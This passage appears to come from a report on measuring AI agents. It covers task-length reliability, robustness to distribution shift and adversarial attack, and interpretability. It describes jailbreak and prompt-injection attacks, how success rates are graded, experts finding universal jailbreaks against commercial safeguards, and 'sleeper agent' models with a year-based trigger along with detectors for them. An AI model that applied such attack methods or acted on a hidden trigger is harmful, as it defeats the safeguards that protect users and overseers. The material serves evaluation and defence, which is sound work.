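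Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) formalized it in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Every log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less is also an average of constant-hazard curves, and a mixture of tasks with rising hazards can produce the same curve. A Weibull fit is ambiguous in the same way. Under Zhao's model of varying difficulty, the fitted k is only a lower limit on the k within tasks. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant hazard on tasks of varied difficulty, the usual fit returned a k of 0.53, lower than Hamilton's figures for leading models. Hamilton's results therefore don't show that an agent's hazard falls as it progresses through a task.

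Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes within tasks, because they share the task's difficulty. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed (pass^2) should equal the chance that one run of an equally difficult two-hour task succeeds. If the hazard rises within tasks, the single task with the same chance of success is shorter than two hours, and if the hazard falls, it is longer. Its length is generally 2^(1/k) hours, so evaluators can work out k by comparing the two success curves.

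Zhao applied this method to METR's published runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. For the most capable models, the results leaned towards a rising hazard. The strictest comparison, which used only pairs of runs from different batches, suggested a rising hazard for all five leading models in METR's older data and three of five in the newer data. But when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models in the newer data showed a clear rise.

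Even this method needs what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data record only whether the agent finished the whole task. Zhao proved that if such data are compatible with the assumption, no analysis of them can show that it is false.

### Steps that get harder inside a longer task

To test the assumption, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a chain of arithmetic in which each step used the previous result and two numbers from lists in the prompt. Each 24-step problem was identical to the first half of a 48-step problem. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Three further experiments gave similar results, including one on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was 31.5 percentage points less likely to get the first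 48 steps right when the task had 96 steps rather than 48.

The longer lists in the prompt accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half of it on gpt-oss-20b. When Qwen3-8B received the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to roughly that of a short task.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) also found that models do worse on longer tasks, based on 10,664 runs of synthetic tasks by nine models. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links, but none succeeded more than 33% of the time with sixteen. Across all tasks, of three simple descriptions, a constant chance of failure per step fit the results best for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long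 runs to 44% in the last third.

That fall is weaker evidence of a rising hazard than it looks. The hazard applies only to runs that are still on track, but the later figure includes steps taken after a first mistake, and Mittal's agents rarely recovered from one. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were also old or small by late 2026 standards.

Mittal and Zhao disagree about the cause. Mittal blames the number of steps, because performance fell faster when the agent's record of its earlier work was shortened. But shortening the record can remove information the agent needs, whereas Zhao's short prompts left out only numbers that the first 24 steps didn't use. Both studies used artificial problems, so neither shows how often real software tasks are harder from the start because they are longer.

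Zhao recommends that benchmarks record at fixed checkpoints whether a run is still correct, and that they include short and long versions of some tasks, with the same beginning. The checkpoint results can show, without relying on the prefix assumption, whether risk builds up faster later in a run. Comparing the short and long versions tests that assumption.

### What this means for high-reliability use

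These disputes hardly affect the 50% trend. Every curve in the table has a 27-hour horizon at 50%, and if each keeps its shape while h doubles every 3.6 months, its horizons at every other success rate double at the same pace. But the predicted date at which an agent becomes dependable varies with the curve. The 99% horizon would reach 27 hours about 22 months after the 50% horizon did under a constant hazard, and about 37 months after it under the Weibull curve with k = 0.6. The 99% horizons these two curves give for today's agents differ 17-fold, which amounts to a 15-month difference in timing if the trend continues and the curve keeps its shape.

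Someone deciding whether to use an agent now can test it on the job in question instead of extrapolating. By the rule of three, about 300 independent runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 99% of the time on tasks of that kind. That many runs is practical for a task that takes a person 20 minutes, but much less so for one that takes 27 hours.

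## How is robustness measured, and does it grow with scale?

Three hundred successful runs are evidence only about tasks like those tested. The inputs may later change because the world changes, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, or because someone wants the system to fail. Evaluators can measure the effect of natural changes with an average, since nobody chose those inputs to cause failures. An attacker searches for the worst input they can find, and average performance is a poor guide to how long that search will take.

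### Natural changes in the data

A distribution shift is a change in the kind of inputs a model receives. Researchers measure its effect by scoring a model on data like its training data, and again on data from a different time, place or source. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley collected new test photographs for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but their ranking barely changed. In 2021, John Miller, Rohan Taori and colleagues found a similar pattern for many other shifts. When they plotted models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, with suitably rescaled axes, the points lay close to a straight line.

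Accuracy on shifted data is therefore largely a measure of capability. To isolate robustness, researchers measure how far a model lies above the line, which they call its effective robustness. Suppose models that score 70% and 80% on familiar photographs typically score 58% and 70% on shifted ones. A model that scores 75% on the familiar set should then score about 64% on the shifted set. If it scores 69% instead, it has five points of effective robustness. The ratio that Rabanser and colleagues use in their agent tests doesn't adjust for capability in this way. In this example, it would be 0.83 for the model with 70% familiar accuracy and 0.88 for the one with 80%, although both lie on the line.

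The correlation is weaker for some shifts, such as classifying tissue samples from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Larger models can even do worse. Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) note in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* that larger models had answered questions about common misconceptions wrongly more often than smaller ones. A plausible reason is that the larger models had learned the popular errors in their training text more thoroughly.

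### Threat models and attack budgets

To measure robustness to an adversary, evaluators first need a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows about the system and can change. In a common threat model for image classifiers, the attacker can see the network's internals and alter each pixel's brightness by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. People barely notice such changes, so the correct label stays the same. In 2021, forecasters tried to predict progress in this setting.

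The attacker of a language model may be a user who wants help the model is meant to refuse, and a successful attack of this kind is called a jailbreak. The attacker may also be an outsider who hides instructions in an email, document or web page that an agent will read, which is called indirect prompt injection.

The attack budget is the number of attempts, or the amount of computing power, money or expert time, that an attacker can use. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that make the model do something it should not. Some evaluators instead count the share of scenarios in which at least one of several attempts works, which gives much higher figures. For example, an attack that works 0.5% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 200 independent attempts.

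Real attempts at the same target are not independent. VentureBeat reports results from the system card (the safety document published with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached about 95% after 15. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder to break than others, and evaluators can't calculate the 200-attempt rate from the single-attempt rate. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the attack never worked in 200 attempts.

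Testing a defence only against a fixed set of attacks makes it look stronger than it is, because developers can train a model to resist those attacks, and a real attacker will try others when one fails. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that automatically generated strings of text worked well against GPT-3.5 Turbo but not against two newer models, possibly because developers had trained the newer models to resist them. Across 37 jailbreak methods, none averaged more than 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale of harmfulness against any of the three models, but an attacker who could pick the best method for each request would have averaged at least 0.95 against each model.

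### Who decides that an attack worked?

If an attacker wants an agent to transfer money, a program can check whether the money moved. Judging whether a chatbot's answer would help a criminal is harder, and researchers usually leave it to an automated grader. Early graders searched the answer for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a successful attack.

Souly and colleagues suspected that such graders exaggerated. An earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that merely translated requests into a little-used language. When they tried to reproduce the result, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They therefore built a benchmark of 313 forbidden requests that have checkable answers, and a grader that scores each response as

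(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2.

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A model that agrees to help but produces nonsense scores zero, the same as one that refuses.

To test the grader, five people rated 1,361 responses to requests disguised by 17 jailbreak methods. The researchers treated each response's median rating as correct and compared several graders' ratings with it.

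| Grader | Average error (0-to-1 scale) | Agreement with people on the ranking of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Language model asked whether the answer was a refusal | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 asked how harmful the answer was | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's content filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench, a classifier trained for the purpose | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT's rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

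The last column is a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. Searching for refusal phrases overstated success by almost half the scale and tended to rank the methods backwards.

Souly and colleagues traced the errors to a side effect of jailbreaks, which can make a model's answers worse. In one experiment they applied the 37 methods to a model with no safety training, which would have answered the requests anyway. The methods that best stopped other models from refusing tended to make this model's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. A grader that checks only for refusals therefore tends to give its highest scores to the methods that damage answers most.

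This trade-off doesn't protect models from skilled attackers. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts obtained forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Graders have improved, but they still disagree. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them on the same responses. StrongREJECT came second to JADES, a newer grader that divides each request into weighted sub-questions. In one dataset of 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, people had judged 73 (22%) to be successful jailbreaks. Mu's figures imply that the grader from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, would have reported a success rate of 26%, and JADES 23%. These rates are close to the human figure partly because errors cancel out. The JailbreakBench grader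 wrongly counted about 30 failed attacks as successes and missed about 18 real successes.

Errors cancel out less when attacks rarely succeed. On Mu's other dataset, which includes refusals, JADES wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. At that rate, if 1% of attacks on a model actually succeeded, the measured success rate would be nearly 7%. The overestimate would probably be smaller in practice, because a well-defended model mostly refuses outright, and refusals are easy to grade.

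### An experiment on size, attack and defence

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues avoided most of the grading problem in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (ICML 2025) by studying classifiers, whose answers are either right or wrong. They mainly used ten models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same text, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They also used models from the newer Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

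The Pythia models learned six tasks: detecting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, choosing the more harmless, checking whether two passwords match, and deciding which of two words is longer. Qwen2.5 models learned the first four. The researchers also tested whether versions of Qwen2.5 with safety training would refuse harmful requests from StrongREJECT.

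Every attack inserted a short string of text into the prompt without changing the correct answer. One attack chose the string at random, and two searched for strings that would mislead the model. The researchers attacked only examples the model had already answered correctly, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes didn't count as successful attacks. They measured how much computation an attacker was allowed in operations, usually as a share of those used to pretrain the model.

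Size alone did not consistently protect models from attack. On film reviews, the stronger search attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on word length, size made no clear difference. Results for the Qwen2.5 classifiers were also mixed. Larger models were steadily harder to break only on the refusal test, and Howe and colleagues attribute this to those models' safety training.

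Chance also had a large effect. In their 2024 account of early results, Howe and colleagues compared copies of the same Pythia model saved at different points in the last 3% of its training. The choice of copy could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. Since each size of Pythia was trained only once, an apparent trend between two neighbouring sizes may be due to chance.

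More computing power helped the attacker much more predictably. Attack success rates rose smoothly with the computing power used in the attack for every model, with or without defences.

The defence was adversarial training, in which researchers attack a model, add the attacked examples to its training data with the correct labels, and train it again. Each round added 200 attacked examples to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

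Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round took more compute, enough that larger models used more in total. Larger models therefore have an advantage when attacked examples, rather than compute, are scarce, for instance because people have to write them by hand.

Howe and colleagues also trained models against attack strings at the end of the prompt, then tested them with strings inserted 90% of the way through it. Large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted strings at the beginning of the prompt. A test that used only strings at the end would have made all of these models look robust.

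In the final paper, training on random strings helped smaller models resist the stronger attack more than it helped larger ones. In 2024, it had seemed that only larger models could learn to resist the attack this way.

### Who gains when both sides spend more?

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues estimated how much computing power A an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent D on adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, the slope s of the resulting line corresponds to

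A ∝ Dˢ.

If the slope s is 1, an attacker has to double their spending whenever the defender does to keep the same success rate. If s were 0.5, a hypothetical value, the attacker would need only 1.41 times as much, so doubling their spending would make them succeed more often. Howe and colleagues found a slope below 1 at every model size they studied, so attackers in their experiments gained whenever both sides doubled their spending.

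They think the defender could still win in the long run, because the lines shifted in the defender's favour as models grew. If that continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it. This is a long extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters, and the plot that best supports it concerns spam detection. The slope was also worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training, as it usually does outside a laboratory. However, the experiment tested only one kind of defence. Developers can combine adversarial training with separate models that screen inputs and outputs, and more efficient ways of generating attacked examples might change the slope.

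In 2024, Howe and colleagues found no simple formula relating model size to attack success. They thought one might still emerge over a wider range of sizes, or with a different measure of robustness.

### The effort needed to defeat real safeguards

The AI Security Institute measures the robustness of commercial systems by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests. By December 2025, they had found one for every system they tested.

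The time needed to break a model had risen sharply in at least one case. The institute compared two leading models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests for help with biological misuse. The experts broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The attacks were about equally effective, with the models complying 98% and 89% of the time, respectively.

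This fortyfold increase comes from only two models and one of the best-defended kinds of request. For another model, the experts needed five hours to find a jailbreak for biological requests and 10 minutes for other malicious requests. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, took 20 minutes. Safeguards on biological requests also varied between developers: one recent model took 30 minutes to break, and another took more than ten times as long.

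Capability explained little of this variation. The institute compared models' robustness to attacks from a public competition with their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and found an R² of 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work developers put into them. It adds that a more capable model may even be easier to attack, for example if it understands a language or code that a weaker monitoring model does not.

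Results from 2026 are not directly comparable with the institute's trend because they concern cyberattacks. The Decoder reports that the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

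### Prompt injection in 2026

The International AI Safety Report's November 2025 update noted that prompt-injection attacks had been succeeding less often. Developers reported further declines in 2026. Anthropic's figures below come from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. OpenAI's come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

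| Test | Model | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attacks on coding agents, 200 attempts per scenario | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Same test | Claude Fable 5 | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Same test | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| 129 browser scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0% | The Decoder |
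| Direct attacks in chat, written by OpenAI's attack model | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| Indirect attacks through tools and outside content | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% | TechRepublic |

The browser test found no failures in 129 scenarios, but by the rule of three, the true failure rate on similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

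Improvements in robustness don't always come from more capable models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, and by extension Fable 5, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. Opus 5 took the lead in July, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5.

### Which numbers are comparable?

The table doesn't show whether Claude or GPT-5.6 is more robust, because OpenAI's 3.77% and Anthropic's 2.0% come from different attacks and scenarios. A rate after 15 attempts also isn't comparable with an average over individual attacks. Even OpenAI's two results for Sol, 0.05% and 3.77%, differ by a factor of 75 because they cover different threat models.

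Comparisons between one developer's successive models are more reliable, as long as the test, the budget and the safeguards stay the same. The fivefold drop from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 on coding attacks is an example. OpenAI reports that its newer Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure only the models' own refusals and exclude the separate classifiers that the full product uses to catch misuse. They would also overstate the improvement if OpenAI had trained Astra on similar attacks.

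Comparing developers' models for robustness requires attacking them all in the same way. Gray Swan's benchmark allows this if everyone uses the same version and number of attempts. Developers have also cooperated on shared tests. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the American and British government institutes co-wrote a report on a large public competition in indirect prompt injection (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

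*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the most direct comparison of jailbreak resistance. FAR.AI, the research organisation where most of the Howe team worked, tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold between models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak costing less than about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break.

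Even this result depends on who is attacking. The AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of pre-release testing, some within hours, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security vendor Penligent. OpenAI says it blocked the specific attacks the institute reported. FAR.AI's $14,000 is a lower limit only for the attacks it tried, and a more skilled attacker might find a cheaper one.

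## How is interpretability measured?

Interpretability researchers usually can't check an explanation of what a neural network is computing against a known correct answer. Instead, they test whether the explanation lets them do what a correct one should, such as predict the model's behaviour or change it in a specific way. An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another.

Published results are also hard to compare. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of interpretability methods, says that researchers use incompatible metrics, often show hand-picked examples, and may leave out simple baselines. It adds that researchers focus more on whether people find an explanation clear than on whether it matches the model.

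### Predicting behaviour from an explanation

The most direct test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do. Barez and colleagues define an explanation's utility as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

Suppose people who have read an explanation of how a bank's loan model works can predict 80% of its decisions. If people who haven't read it can predict 75%, the explanation has added only five percentage points. The same method works for debugging, by subtracting the chance that people fix an error without the explanation from the chance that they fix it with the explanation.

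Such studies are expensive, so researchers often use language models in place of people. A model reads passages that activate a unit inside the network and writes a short description, such as "baseball". A judge model then uses the description to predict which of several new passages activate the unit. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses 14 new passages per unit, ten of them random. Random passages rarely activate any given unit, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports 84% for one widely used set of units, which is only about 13 percentage points better than always answering "no".

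### Intervening on the mechanism

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. In activation patching, researchers run the model on one input, replace some of its activations with those from another input, and see how the output changes.

Interchange intervention accuracy tests whether researchers have found where a model stores a piece of information. They copy the activations at that location from one input to another, and the score is the share of these swaps that produce the predicted output. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from arithmetic. A model that adds two-digit numbers might store whether to carry a one. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If researchers have found where the model stores it, copying those activations from the second sum into the first should change the answer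 from 42 to 32.

Other researchers look for a circuit, meaning the set of components and connections that carries out a task. To test one, they replace everything outside the circuit with activations from a contrasting input. The circuit's faithfulness is

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing))/(m(whole model) − m(nothing)),

where m measures how strongly the model prefers one answer over another, and "nothing" means that the researchers have replaced every component. If f is 1, the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. Any circuit becomes faithful if it is large enough, so Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. They then take the average distance between f and 1, so a perfect method scores 0.

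Even a faithful circuit may not be the whole mechanism. A model often has several pathways that can produce the same behaviour, so disabling the one it normally uses may change little. Barez and colleagues also recommend checking specificity, which is whether an intervention leaves other behaviours unchanged. For example, damaging a large part of a model would stop it from adding correctly, but that wouldn't show where it does addition.

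### Rebuilding the activations from simpler parts

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it a poor unit of explanation. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find better units. Its encoder turns a layer's activations x into a much longer list h, in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder uses h to produce an approximate copy x̂. In the basic version, training minimises

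‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term penalises errors in the copy, and the second penalises large or numerous entries in h. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that each entry in h, called a latent, will correspond to one concept that people can recognise.

They measure sparsity by the average number of active latents, typically 20 to 200 out of many thousands. They measure fidelity by putting the copy into the running model and seeing how much worse it gets at predicting text. If H is the model's average prediction error (its loss), then

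loss recovered = (H with the copy − H with zeros)/(H normally − H with zeros).

Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, but rises to 2.3 with the copy and to 12 when the researchers set the layer's activations to zero. The copy then recovers 97% of the loss. Setting the activations to zero raises the loss so much that even a mediocre copy can get a high score.

Neither number measures whether the latents mean anything. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large autoencoder could copy every activation perfectly with a single active latent and explain nothing. Sparsity can also distort the latents. A latent for words that start with S may respond to 95% of them but not to an arbitrary 5%, because more specific latents respond to those words instead. Anyone who relied on the latent's label would be wrong about the missing words.

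### Planting something to find

Researchers can test an interpretability method on data they generated themselves, where they already know the structure it should find. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations from known features and checked whether autoencoders recovered them. The data satisfy the autoencoders' main assumption, that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real model. One type of autoencoder reconstructed the activations more accurately without learning the true features, so good reconstruction doesn't prove that an explanation is good.

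Mueller and colleagues trained a model to use a known circuit for a simple language task, completing sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They then measured how well each method ranked the circuit's true connections above the others. The best method had an AUROC of 0.81. Patching every connection one at a time, which measures each effect exactly, scored 0.28, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Patching had come first on this task in GPT-2 Small, where the true circuit isn't known. Mueller and colleagues suggest that testing connections separately may miss their joint effects. They also ran this slow method on fewer examples.

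For safety, the most relevant test is whether a tool can find a planted flaw. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied "sleeper agent" models, which behaved normally when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 and harmfully when it indicated 2024. They built a detector from simple exchanges in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. They subtracted the average activations for "no" from those for "yes" to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activations pointed in that direction. Barez and colleagues report that the detector had an AUROC above 99%, although the exchanges used to build it included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

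The result is encouraging, but the planted flaw may have been unusually easy to see. MacDiarmid and colleagues argued that the detector worked because triggered and ordinary prompts produced such different activations that many directions would have separated them. Tests with planted flaws can expose a tool that fails, but a tool that passes may still miss fainter flaws that arise in ordinary training.

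### Controls for explanations that only look right

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its classification. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds of map by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change completely. Some maps did, but those made by a method called guided backpropagation barely changed and still outlined the object in the picture. People could easily have mistaken these outlines for an explanation of the network's decision.

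In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the same control to automated descriptions by training sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. Descriptions of the latents scored about as well as those for trained models. A high description score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

Probes need a different control. A probe is a classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. A powerful probe may simply memorise which words have which label. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training the same probe on a control task with randomly assigned labels. The probe's selectivity is

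accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

For example, a complex probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 93% on random labels has a selectivity of 4 points. A simpler probe that scores 96% and 70% has a selectivity of 26 points, which is much better evidence that the activations encode parts of speech.

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can remove the probe's direction w from the activations h,

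h′ = h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w,

and see whether the model gets worse at a task that should depend on it. If it does, the model was probably using the information, unless the removal also damaged something else. If it doesn't, the model may have a second copy elsewhere.

Some newer tools train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations in plain words. Barez and colleagues report a common and severe failure in which the tool reconstructs the original prompt and guesses the answer from it. The answer may then be correct without revealing anything about how the other model processed the prompt.

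### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

By 2024, sparse autoencoders had become one of the most popular interpretability tools, but researchers mostly compared them with one another. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with simpler methods on two tasks, using the open models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. One task was to detect whether a passage contains a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The other was to steer the model to include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions.

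The study covered 500 concepts at each of four layers (two per model), and the supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
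|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model or prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method by Wu and colleagues | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder latent matched by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the passage | 0.914 | not tested |

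The difference between average activations, essentially MacDiarmid's method, beat the autoencoders on both tasks. Poor labels caused much of the autoencoders' detection problem. Choosing latents with the training examples raised their AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, but did not improve steering. Detection on this benchmark is a weak test of interpretability, because counting words does at least as well without using the model's internals.

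Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the autoencoders' poor results were partly due to the labels, which a language model had written. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up by labelling latents with the topic tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They filtered out latents with a low score on a measure that predicts steering ability, then kept up to 50 matches per forum. On several forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but worse than prompting.

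This partly answers AxBench by showing that some latents steer well. But a user who picks a latent at random will probably do no better than before, since 100 random latents with their original labels performed about as poorly in this study as in AxBench. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts. Prompting worked better on the Stack Exchange topics than on those concepts, and LoRA might have too.

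Mueller and colleagues' benchmark doesn't use the autoencoders' labels, so the quality of the labels can't explain the autoencoders' results. For each concept, the researchers trained a selector to pick the most useful latents, and did the same with ordinary neurons. In one test, Llama-3.1 8B answered multiple-choice science questions, and the researchers tried to change which position it treated as holding the right answer. Averaged over layers, the intervention had the predicted effect 69% of the time with neurons and 55% with latents. With a supervised method that learned its own directions for the task, it did so 74% of the time. Latents were no better than neurons in nearly all the other tests.

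No method reliably found the carried one in addition. The best result was 54% for Llama, averaged over layers, and Gemma-2-2B's results were at chance. The models may not store a carry at all, or may store it in a form that these methods can't represent. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, reports that more flexible, non-linear methods did substantially better on this kind of problem. Those gains need a control, because such methods can match even a randomly initialised network to whatever mechanism the researchers propose, according to a 2025 result cited by Barez and colleagues.

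### Can the benchmarks tell good tools from bad?

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types and scored them on eight metrics. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow concepts together, reconstructed activations slightly less well than some other types but did best on five of the eight metrics. For most other types, a larger dictionary of latents improved reconstruction but made it harder to separate one concept from another. Developers who measured only reconstruction would have missed both the advantages of Matryoshka autoencoders and this drawback of larger dictionaries.

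Two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka did best have since proved unreliable. Chanin, also an author of SAEBench, checked six of SAEBench's metrics in May 2026. One of the two unreliable metrics, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned a shortcut, such as guessing people's professions from their gender. Researchers delete the latents most closely linked to gender and see whether the classifier then judges professions more accurately. The other, targeted probe perturbation, tests whether deleting the latents for one category affects only that category's classifier.

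When researchers delete 500 latents, both scores fall as an autoencoder is trained, which would mean that training makes it worse if the scores were accurate. On artificial data with known features, better autoencoders scored lower on the first metric when many latents were deleted. The second metric is also very noisy. With 50 latents deleted, one standard autoencoder scored 0.094 on average, but repeated runs varied so much that two autoencoders would have to differ by at least 0.083 for a single comparison to be reliable.

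The other metrics were better but had difficulty distinguishing the small design changes that researchers usually want to compare. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder three times each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several other scores, a different variant came first in each of the three training runs. The most reliable test of quality was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, so more data may be part of the solution.

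Barez and colleagues propose judging every method on five criteria: whether it identifies the right components, how much of the behaviour it explains, whether its results are stable, whether interventions confirm them, and whether people can use them. They concede that covering all five would take a lot of resources and that any passing threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. The benchmarks AxBench, MIB and SAEBench mostly cover interventions and reconstruction, and none of them tests whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do.

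### Are larger models easier to interpret?

In 2023, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested how well people could understand individual units in nine vision models. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly activated a unit, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Units were no easier to understand in larger models or in models trained on more data. No modern model did better than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

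Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, instead tested probes trained to detect six properties relevant to safety, such as whether a statement is false or a request is harmful, and found a clear improvement with size. They tested 20 language models from five families, with 32 to a million labelled examples for each probe. The examples came in pairs that differed only in the words that determined the label, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by counting words.

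They define a probe's error E as 1 − AUROC, so 0.5 is guessing. With a million labels, the error falls as a power law in the size of the model:

E(N) = A·N^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters in billions. For probes that detect false statements in the Qwen2.5 family, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22. The measured error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, to 0.056 for the largest, with 72 billion. Each doubling in size cuts the error by about 14%, so halving it takes a model roughly 23 times as large.

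With fewer labels, the error is higher:

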